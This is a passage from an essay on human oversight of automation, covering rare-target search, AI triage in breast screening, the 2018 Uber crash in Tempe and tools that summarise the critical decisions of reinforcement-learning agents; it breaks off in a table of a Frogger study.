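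Misleading people about prevalence has a similar effect. After 20% of correct "no" answers, Schwark and colleagues told people that they had missed a target. People then found more targets but gave more false alarms, and an employer using this method would have to keep deceiving its staff. Rewards don't require deception. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although prevalence affected performance more than reward did.

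The results of Evans and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how a lower criterion would affect screening. If 10,000 women attended and 30 had cancer, radiologists with the laboratory error rates instead of the clinic ones would find about five more cancers and recall about 700 more healthy women for further tests, or about 130 for each extra cancer. This probably overstates the extra recalls, because the test cases produced far more false alarms than ordinary screening does. Still, because nearly everyone screened is healthy, even a small rise in the false-alarm rate affects many people.

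Chen and Howe tested whether artificial targets would be a better use of radiologists' time than double reading. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each screening mammogram and a third settles disagreements. The researchers simulated this with seven pairs of volunteers, who searched for faint letters in one experiment and for blurred discs resembling tumours in another. In the alternative, only one person read each image, and volunteers used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target. This raised target prevalence from 4% to 44%.

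Volunteers found more targets with the extra images but also gave more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. The comparison was also with double reading, a harder test than comparing one reader who sees artificial targets with one who does not.

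### Inserting artificial threats into real bags

Many countries require airports to use artificial targets. In a system called Threat Image Projection, software adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the item, the system immediately displays a message that it was artificial. Employers use the results to monitor each screener, and anyone whose monthly score falls below the standard has to take further training.

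Threat Image Projection largely avoids the loss of trust that Bainbridge feared from artificial failures, since a fake gun in a bag gives the screener no reason to think the X-ray machine is faulty. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners found the work more engaging with the system, and airports that used it detected more threats than those that did not. But those airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are secret, so the system's benefit is hard for outsiders to assess.

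Becker and colleagues tested the underlying idea with *probe trials*, which are extra images with a known target, followed by feedback. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among 12 similar shapes. The control session had 250 displays, of which 10% contained a T, and gave no feedback. The other session added 50 displays with feedback. Some students saw these together in the middle of the session, half of them with a T, while others saw them scattered throughout, all with a T. With either arrangement, students found more of the real targets than in the control session, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

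The second experiment tested whether the benefit extends to targets absent from the probes. The 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 probes contained each letter. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more the students improved at finding it. When all the probes contained one letter, students did not improve at all on the other.

The third experiment used an eye tracker to find out why. Thirty-two students searched larger displays, with one letter in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. The table combines the results for both letters.

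| Measure | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets found | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| Real targets that students never looked at | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Objects inspected before correctly answering "no" | 16.5 | 16.8 |

When there were probes, students looked first at objects resembling the letter that appeared most often in the probes, and so were less likely to overlook that letter. They did not search more of the display. Probes also did not significantly change how often students looked at a target and failed to recognise it.

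In the fourth experiment, with 81 students, probes worked even without feedback. Overall, detection of the common probe letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, but that increase could be due to chance. The main benefit therefore appears to come from making targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because a missed probe cannot change how common someone thinks targets are.

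Bahner's students showed a similar limitation: experiencing missed alarms did not make them better at checking diagnoses. Screeners at an airport that inserts mostly handguns may get better at finding handguns but no better at finding an unfamiliar explosive. Varied probes might help people find weapons in general, because weapons belong to a common category in a way that T and O do not, but these experiments did not test that. The rarity of false alarms in the experiments also offers limited reassurance about bag screening, because people seldom mistake an L for a T, whereas many harmless things in a bag look suspicious.

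The number of probes needed would also be a practical problem. In the first experiment, the scattered probes raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in breast screening, where about 0.3% of women have cancer, a clinic would have to insert one artificial cancer for every three real mammograms. One for every 50 would raise prevalence to only about 2%, the level at which Miyazaki's students missed a third of the tools.

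An employer could also teach people what harmless things look like, so that anything else stands out. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted item and then searched simulated bags for threats. They could search effectively after this training. The approach suits unforeseen threats because the training does not require examples of them.

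### Letting software decide how much to read

Artificial cancers add to radiologists' work, but software can reduce it by sorting mammograms by risk, a form of *triage*, to pick out those that most need attention. The largest test of this approach is MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

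In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's reading workload and the cancers found. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published its main result, the number of *interval cancers*, in *The Lancet*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next scheduled screening. They include cancers that radiologists missed and some that grew quickly after the screening.

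| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the true difference could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse, but it does not establish that the AI reduced interval cancers.

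Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. The others might have turned up at the next screening, years later or never. Twenty-three of the 76 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and these are the most likely to be harmless.

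The trial did not show why fewer readings found more cancers. The software's marks may have drawn attention to cancers that radiologists would have overlooked. Triage also changes the prevalence of cancer in each group of mammograms. Suppose 10,000 women include 60 with cancer, and the software gives its highest score to 1,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer. One in 20 of the high-risk mammograms shows cancer, compared with one in 900 of the rest. For a radiologist who can see the scores, the low-prevalence effect should be weaker in the high-risk group and stronger in the low-risk group.

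### Following the software and overruling it

MASAI compared whole screening systems, so its averages show little about what radiologists do when the software is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues tested this directly in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

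| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half of the time. This is strong evidence of automation bias among professionals doing a familiar task, but the size of the effect in a clinic is less certain. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so it is unclear how many of the errors the radiologists would have made unaided. Because the rating scale has several steps, a wrong rating also does not always change whether a woman gets further tests.

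Radiologists can also dismiss correct warnings from the software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), software acted as the first reader and a radiologist as the second. In 1,760 readings, the second reader missed 45 cancers, including 13 that the software had correctly flagged. Telling radiologists to distrust the software would therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

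The software had missed the other 32 cancers as well, which suggests that a cancer too faint for the software is often too faint for a person. But these figures cover only the radiologists' misses, so they leave out any cancers that radiologists caught after the software had missed them. In a system like MASAI's, a cancer too faint for the software may get a low score and therefore only one human reading. That radiologist can see the low score and rarely finds cancer among such mammograms. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checkers spent less time on a statement when the AI was confident about it, and radiologists may do the same.

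### Checking the low-risk group

Triage gives more of the readers' limited attention to high-risk images instead of spreading it evenly. MASAI is good evidence that, on average, this doesn't cause more cancers to be missed. But the software could still regularly score an unusual type of cancer as low risk without this showing in the average. Tools that select situations using a driving agent's own estimates of what matters have the same weakness.

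Random second readings are an inefficient way to find such errors. In the example above, the low-risk group of 9,000 women included ten with cancer. If the single reader misses 30% of these cancers, three go undetected, or one in 3,000 mammograms. A large screening programme would then need about 9,000 random second readings for a 95% chance of including one missed cancer, and the second reader might miss it too. These extra readings would undo much of the reduction in readings from triage.

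Reviewing interval cancers takes less work because the diagnosis shows which earlier mammograms to inspect. According to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, studies have found visible signs on earlier mammograms in up to half of the cancers they examined, although some of these signs looked harmless at the time. European guidelines already recommend regular reviews of this kind. A programme that uses triage could also check the score its software gave each earlier mammogram. If one type of cancer repeatedly received low scores, the programme could send similar mammograms to a second reader and use known examples as test cases. These changes would come too late for the women whose cancers revealed the pattern, and the reviews would not include slow-growing cancers until they caused symptoms or a later screening found them.

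## The 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe

A radiologist can study a mammogram for as long as necessary, but the operator of a self-driving car may have only a few seconds to notice a hazard. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake, and Uber was supposed to make sure she did.

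The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had added its own driving software to the car, a Volvo SUV. The software combined readings from radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The car was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes.

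### The last six seconds

Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The car was doing about 44 mph in the right-hand lane.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still | Looking down |
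| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and begins a one-second pause | Looking down |
| About 1 | Pausing | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
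| 0.02 | Loses control of the car to the operator | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where that object had been. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as a new object and could not determine that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

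Uber added the one-second pause deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it gave the operator no alert during that second. After the pause, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make a collision less severe.

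The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber disabled them whenever its software was driving, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its systems on, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. With those systems disabled, only the operator could prevent a collision if Uber's software recognised a hazard too late.

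### What an attentive operator could have done

The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, when it was 243 feet away. The police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or about 29.6 feet per second squared. At 44 mph, which is 64.5 feet per second, it would need

64.5² / (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

to stop. An operator watching the road could therefore have waited (243 − 70) / 64.5, or about 2.7 seconds, after the bend and still stopped in time. The NTSB gives a stricter limit of 1.9 seconds, apparently because it subtracted the time needed to stop from the time left before impact. That leaves some margin, because a braking car covers less ground than one travelling at full speed. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

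When Vasquez looked up, the car was about 60 feet from the pedestrian and needed about 65 feet to stop, so even an instant reaction would not have stopped it in time. Braking at that point could still have reduced the force of the impact.

The street lighting was good enough for a driver to see Herzberg. In a police test four nights later, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. However, the officer knew someone would be there, and people miss more targets when targets are rare.

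Video from inside the car showed that Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In roughly the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Looking away did not lead to a crash that time, and would not have on most laps.

Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. On the night of the crash, the software had prompted her to take over only once, 19 minutes earlier. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, so these critical cases were not especially rare, but serious failures were. Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its software driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. None involved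 the car hitting a pedestrian, so neither an operator's experience nor the company's crash records gave much warning of this crash.

### How Uber checked its operators

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the person in the driver's seat was supposed to call out obstacles and traffic signs, while the person beside them checked on a laptop whether the software had detected each one. This gave both of them a reason to keep looking at the road even when the car was driving well.

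Uber then combined the two jobs and gave the remaining operator a dashboard tablet for reporting problems. The company told the NTSB that the tablet made reporting simple enough for one person and that the change allowed it to run more cars. Some employees heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, although Uber says cost was not a factor. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, were using two people in each car, according to Fortune (2019).

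The NTSB accepted that the tablet had simplified reporting, but found that removing the second person left the remaining operator with more to do. The change also removed someone who could spot a hazard or remind the operator to pay attention. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. Managers then showed him a video of him still typing on his phone after the car moved off, which he did not remember doing. Uber fired him. He and another operator fired for taking a photo told Wired that they would not have done it with a colleague in the car. They had an interest in blaming the change, but Caplinger's surprise at the video suggests that operators were poor judges of their own attention.

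The same kind of video could have shown Uber what Vasquez was doing, because every car had a camera facing the operator. But managers checked the recordings infrequently, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash. Nobody watched the operators live either, and one supervisor said this was because the company did not want them to feel spied on.

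Relying on reports of phone use became riskier once operators worked alone, because the person best placed to make them was no longer in the car. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's video checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and fired nine. It kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody can work out how common phone use was among the operators it checked.

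If an operator used a phone on one trip in five, a check of 14 random trips would have a 95% chance of including at least one with phone use. A manager would not need to watch each trip in full. Ten random frames recorded while the car was moving on Vasquez's last trip would, on average, have shown her looking down in three or four. Uber had 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe, so each supervisor would have had about 16 people to check.

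Uber took some measures to keep operators attentive. Its three-week training included motorised dummies that moved into the car's path, and operators were supposed to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The company banned phones and hung a reminder poster in the garage. But the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency or developed effective measures against it. It pointed out that Uber could have regularly reviewed video to detect phone use, check whether operators kept their hands in position and help managers coach them.

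Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to urge them to put a second operator back in every car. He also complained that some operators seemed poorly trained and that the car division had damaged a vehicle nearly every other day in February.

### Mind wandering with eyes on the road

A camera can show that an operator is looking at a phone, but not that an operator watching the road is thinking about something else. In *A Preliminary Study on the Influence of Automation over Mind Wandering Frequency*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) tested whether automation makes mind wandering more common. Six men from the French aerospace research organisation ONERA each completed two 45-minute sessions on different days. In one, they chose whether a simulated drone should go left or right around obstacles. In the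 other, they watched automation steer the drone, pressed a button to acknowledge each manoeuvre, and had to intervene if the drone came too close to an obstacle, so they pressed buttons about equally often in both sessions.

About every two minutes, participants answered a questionnaire about where their attention had just been. The table shows the median share of answers that the researchers counted as mind wandering.

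| Part of the session | Steering by hand | Monitoring automation |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 40% | 40% |
| Second half | 40% | 80% |

Participants also found monitoring less demanding than steering, with median workload ratings of 3 and 7 out of 20, respectively. The automation made one error, three-quarters of the way through the session, and mind wandering decreased slightly afterwards. The researchers suggest that participants paid less attention as they learned that the automation was reliable, and that the error made them less complacent.

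The study is too small to establish this. The researchers report a p-value of 0.002 for the difference in the second half, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about twice in 1,000 experiments. If each of the six people counts only once, their test cannot give a p-value below about 0.03, so the analysis seems to have treated several measurements from the same person as independent. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The study also relied on participants to notice and report their own mind wandering.

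Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler studied mind wandering in pilots preparing to land in a simulator. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) report in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that the pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they had no interaction with the system. In their drone paper, the same researchers say Casner and Schooler found no significant correlation between mind wandering and the level of automation, only more mind wandering when pilots were not interacting with their surroundings. Both descriptions suggest that people's minds wander more when they have nothing to do. The drone experiment adds that pressing a button to acknowledge the automation's actions may not be enough to hold someone's attention. Uber's old two-person routine required more than that, because operators had to find each obstacle themselves.

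It is unclear whether complacency causes mind wandering. The review points out that operators might let their minds wander because they trust the automation, or that mind wandering might come first and make them more willing to trust it.

### Who was responsible?

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It named three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it attributed to the company's inadequate safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it named were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department. The NTSB does not determine legal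 liability.

The case against Vasquez is that she knew the rule and broke it. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the court, according to Newsday (2023). Streaming service records showed that her account was playing a television programme for the whole trip. Someone who starts a programme on a phone has chosen to stop paying attention, unlike someone whose mind drifts during a dull task.

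Vasquez told the NTSB she had been using the dashboard tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The inward-facing camera did not show what she was looking at, and the streaming records prove only that the programme was playing. If the lawyers were right, Uber would bear more of the blame, because it gave operators something to read while they were meant to be watching the road.

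Marc Green, a human factors specialist, argues in *Death By Uber 3* that Vasquez's job required attention that people cannot sustain. He criticises the Tempe police for judging Vasquez by the standards of ordinary drivers. He cites a simulator study in which drivers took about 0.9 seconds to respond when a vehicle entered their lane, while people supervising an automated car took about 2.4 seconds. In another experiment he cites, people who had seen the automation miss some pedestrians stayed alert and avoided collisions. When the automation detected every pedestrian in a series of trials and then missed one, most people's cars hit that pedestrian.

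A delay of 2.4 seconds would have exceeded the NTSB's limit of 1.9 seconds but fallen just within the limit of 2.7 seconds calculated from the braking distance. Green may therefore be right that an operator looking at the road could have failed to stop in time, although reaction times from a simulator are only a rough guide to what would have happened in Tempe. But Vasquez had been looking down for five seconds, and Green accepts that she would have had a better chance if she had been watching the road. His evidence is a stronger argument against Uber's reliance on a lone operator than a defense of Vasquez for watching television.

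The NTSB called the operator's distraction deliberate, but also described it as a typical effect of automation complacency. Both can be true, because each operator chooses whether to pick up a phone, but the design of the job affects how many do. When Google let employees test self-driving cars on their commutes in 2013, some typed on their phones or slept, according to Wired, and the company ended the experiment within weeks. Uber had already caught operators using phones in its occasional video checks, so it had good reason to expect that others were too.

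Prosecutors charged only the operator, Vasquez. In March 2019, the county attorney handling the case found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended that the police investigate her further, Fortune (2019) reported. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Her lawyer had argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

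### Safety operators since the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It went back to two people per car and limited each person to four hours a shift in the driver's seat. It left the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause from its own software. When the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

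Such a chime would have sounded repeatedly during Vasquez's trip. Whether a chime during her final look down could have prevented the crash depends on how soon it sounded. If it had sounded after three seconds, she would have had about 1.8 seconds to start braking in time to stop. After four seconds, she would have had about 0.8 seconds. A shorter delay would leave more time to react but would also produce more chimes when an operator looked away for a good reason, such as checking a mirror.

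The NTSB said that these changes began to address the problems with oversight. Its evidence that they worked is mostly about the software. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the updated software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the point of impact and braked in time to avoid her. The NTSB does not report whether operators looked away less often or reacted faster after the changes. Uber could have measured this by comparing video from before and after it introduced the chime.

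Some of the same methods are in use today. ComfortDelGro's *Behind Autonomous Vehicle Familiarisation* (2026) describes how the transport company prepares self-driving vehicles for Singapore's roads. Its safety operators watch the vehicle and the traffic, take control when necessary and report unusual behaviour, such as excessive hesitation at a junction. They attend a briefing before each day's driving, and qualified supervisors ride with them during training. The company also reviews in-vehicle video and provides refresher courses. The company does not say how often it reviews video or how it chooses recordings, and it gives no figures on whether these measures keep operators more attentive.

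Reporting hesitation at junctions gives operators something to look for on an uneventful trip, which may help them stay alert. But an operator who is good at noticing awkward driving can still be slow to react to sudden danger. A company could test whether the reporting keeps operators ready for emergencies by staging rare hazards on a closed track late in a long shift and measuring how quickly they brake.

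By 2019, California required companies testing vehicles with nobody inside to monitor each vehicle's status remotely and continuously. A remote operator who relied on the software for alerts would have been little help in Tempe, because the software did not recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. To have any chance of stopping the car, the operator would have had to be watching that car's cameras already, which becomes less likely the more vehicles one person supervises.

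## Showing people the critical decisions of a driving agent

The operator in Tempe had completed the test route 73 times with the software driving, but she would have learned little from most of that driving about how the car handled an emergency. An explanation tool could search recorded or simulated driving for the most critical moments and show an operator only those. If the tool chooses well, an operator might learn more from ten situations than from many hours on the road.

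Researchers have mostly tested this idea on agents trained by *reinforcement learning*. The agent tries actions, such as braking or steering left in a simulated car, and receives a *reward*, a number its designers assign to each outcome. It might gain a few points for making progress and lose many for crashing. The agent gradually learns a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. Many agents also learn *action values*. The value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on. Later rewards usually count for less in this total.

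### Two ways to score a situation

An agent's choice of action matters more when the possible actions differ more in value. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) defined a *critical state* as a state in which the value of the best action exceeds the average value of all the actions by more than a chosen threshold. HIGHLIGHTS, a tool that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced the same year, uses the difference in value between the best and worst actions instead.

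Suppose a delivery van can brake, keep its speed or steer to one side, and the agent driving it estimates these values:

| Situation | Brake | Keep speed | Steer aside | Best minus average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead | 10 | −90 | 8 | 34 | 100 |
| Open road | 8 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

The three values in the top row average −24, so the best action is 34 points above the average and 100 above the worst action. On the open road, these gaps are only 1 and 2. A tool that shows the situations with the largest gaps would choose the one with the pedestrian, whichever gap it uses.

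The scores can disagree when there are many possible actions. Huang and colleagues divided steering into 200 of them. If 199 are worth 10 points and one, which would send the car into a barrier, is worth −90, the best action scores only half a point above the average but 100 points above the worst. A car on an open road can nearly always do something disastrous, so HIGHLIGHTS could rate much of an ordinary drive as important. Subtracting the average instead of the worst value avoids this, but it gives a low score to a situation where exactly one action would be deadly.

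*From Actions to Words* (2025), which uses HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline for newer text summaries, explains how the tool builds a summary. HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in simulation and scores each situation. If a new situation scores higher than the lowest-scoring one in the summary, the tool swaps it in and adds the neighbouring moments for context. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary, so that the summary doesn't fill up with near-identical moments.

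*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that in Pac-Man, subtracting the worst value picks out moments when Pac-Man is right next to food or close to a ghost. Those are sensible choices, but a competent Pac-Man agent already estimates the value of food and ghosts well.

### Dangers the agent has not recognised

Both scores use the agent's own estimates. If the van's agent has not detected a pedestrian, it will give the three actions the values 10, 9 and 8, as it would on an open road. The situation then scores 1 or 2, although keeping the same speed would kill someone. The tool leaves the situation out of the summary because the agent's estimates are wrong. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because including this situation would also mean including every stretch of open road.

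A critical state differs from a critical case because it depends on the agent's estimate of what would happen after a wrong action, not on what would actually happen. Uber's software did not predict a collision in Tempe until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a score calculated from its predictions would probably have stayed low until then.

In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) produced this kind of blind spot in a driving simulator. They trained an agent among pedestrians who crossed carefully, either at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then used a second program, trained on scenes from the simulator, to generate scenes for which the agent predicted a low future reward. This score differs from the two above, but it also uses the agent's own estimates. The generated scenes contained other cars, traffic lights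 and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person.

The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned that hitting people was bad. They tested it in a version of the simulator in which pedestrians looked at their phones and crossed without checking for traffic, and it ran them over, which confirmed the suspicion. The lack of scenes with pedestrians had been a useful clue only because the researchers knew to expect them. The clue was also ambiguous, because the program that generated the scenes had learned from the agent's own driving, in which people rarely stepped in front of the car. The program might have been unable to produce such a scene, whatever the agent had learned.

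The same method can reveal an agent's error more directly. In the game Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues generated scenes in which the agent strongly favoured a particular action. The scenes for every action showed little oxygen, although going up was the only sensible choice. When they then watched the agent play, it mostly died by suffocation. A person who knows the game can spot this error from a handful of images, because they show the danger and the agent's choice is visibly wrong.

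### Measuring the damage in simulation

One way around the problem is to test what happens after a bad action instead of asking the agent for an estimate. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods et al., 2024) points out that earlier evaluations of these scores mostly checked whether high-scoring situations mattered and tended to ignore situations that mattered but scored low. The paper defines the *true criticality* of a moment as the average reward lost if the agent takes random actions for a number of steps and then returns to its policy. Grushin and colleagues estimate it by replaying the same moment many times in a simulator.

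Replaying is too slow to use while a vehicle is moving. The researchers therefore measured how true criticality relates to a quick score computed from the agent's own outputs. They used this relationship to calculate a *safety margin*, the number of random actions the agent could take while the expected loss stayed, with high confidence, within a chosen limit. In the video game Beamrider, an operator who watched only the 5% of moments with the smallest margins would have seen 47% of the agent's losses, compared with about 5% for an operator who watched a random 5% of moments.

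True criticality can also miss dangerous moments because of how it is defined. Suppose the van's agent is about to drive into a pedestrian it has not noticed. Its policy is to keep its speed, which would actually lose 90 points, while braking would earn 10 and steering aside would earn 8. A random action would average −24 points, which is 66 better than the policy, so the true criticality is −66. A tool that flags only large positive values would rank this among the safest moments of the trip. The tool could catch the error from the simulation's results if it also flagged moments when random actions improve the outcome.

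### The 2018 study of critical states

Huang and colleagues tested whether seeing critical states helps people decide when to take control. They trained two agents to steer a car along a simulated highway with slower traffic, agent A for 10,000 rounds and agent B for 3,000. The agents crashed at similar rates, A once per 700 time steps and B once per 640, partly because the cars could not brake and some crashes were unavoidable. But B failed in a few simple situations that A could handle.

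For each agent, the researchers recorded 10,000 time steps and kept the 10% with the highest critical-state scores. They sorted these into ten sets of similar situations and chose the highest-scoring one from each set to show people. They divided sixty online participants into three groups. One group saw the critical states, another saw what each agent did in random situations, and the third watched each agent drive for a minute. Everyone then looked at nine new situations, seven of them critical, and rated how likely they would be to take control from each agent.

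People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from B, the worse agent, than from A. The other two groups made no significant distinction between the agents. A minute of driving gives almost no information about the difference between one crash in 700 steps and one in 640. But people could see in a still picture that some of B's critical states looked wrong, because B treated harmless situations as urgent.

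The result is weaker evidence that people would take control at the right moments. The statistical test combined all seven critical situations, and B failed in only some of them, so participants might have trusted B less in general without knowing where it would go wrong. They also gave ratings on a questionnaire instead of controlling a car. Seeing critical states made people less likely overall to take control from either agent, which is helpful when the agent is right but could be dangerous in situations B could not handle. When people rated their trust directly, the preference for A was not statistically significant.

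Huang and colleagues recognised that an agent can fail to treat a dangerous situation as critical, and argued that people can use the omission as a warning. If a passenger sees the car stop for red lights and for pedestrians on crossings, but never for someone crossing elsewhere, the passenger should be ready to take over when someone does cross elsewhere. Rupprecht and colleagues used the same reasoning with their generated scenes.

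An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that people are not very good at noticing when critical states are missing. The researchers split 72 participants into six groups and asked them about an agent that played Pong, in which a paddle has to hit a moving ball. Five groups saw invented sets of critical states, while the sixth learned only that the agent won 95% of the time. One set contained a wrong action. Another left out balls arriving from above, which implied that the agent did not treat them as critical. People who saw the wrong action trusted the agent much less than people who saw a correct set. The omission did not significantly reduce trust, and although people in that group were somewhat more inclined to take control, the difference could have been due to chance. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

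It's also reasonable for people to infer little from an omission. The driving tool chose ten situations out of about 1,000 that had passed its cut-off. A viewer who sees no pedestrian among the ten cannot tell whether the agent ignores pedestrians, the recording contained none, or the tool grouped them with something else. A longer summary would make omissions more informative but take longer to watch.

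People also have to guess how the agent will behave in situations they have not seen. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found that how they do this varies by task. They may infer the agent's goal and reason from it, or assume that the agent will repeat what it did in a similar situation. Choosing examples to suit the method people were using sometimes helped them predict the agent's actions. An operator who has seen a van stop at a crossing and infers that its goal is to avoid hitting people, for example, will expect it to stop for them anywhere, which would have been a mistake with Rupprecht's agent.

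### Common and rare situations

A tool can also select situations by how often they occur. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) compared this rule with several others, using agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then jump across a river on floating logs. They built three agents: a good one, one that saw cars from so far away that it crossed the road too cautiously, and one penalized so heavily for falling into the river that it never tried to cross.

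Participants watched short clips of all three agents and judged how advanced a level each could reach and how much help it needed. The researchers called the agents "players" so that participants would believe they were watching people. After excluding careless answers, they analysed the responses of 77 participants. The table shows how far participants' comparison of the three agents was from the truth, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is as wrong as possible.

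| Clips shown | Error in judging level reached | Error in judging need for help |
|---|---|---|
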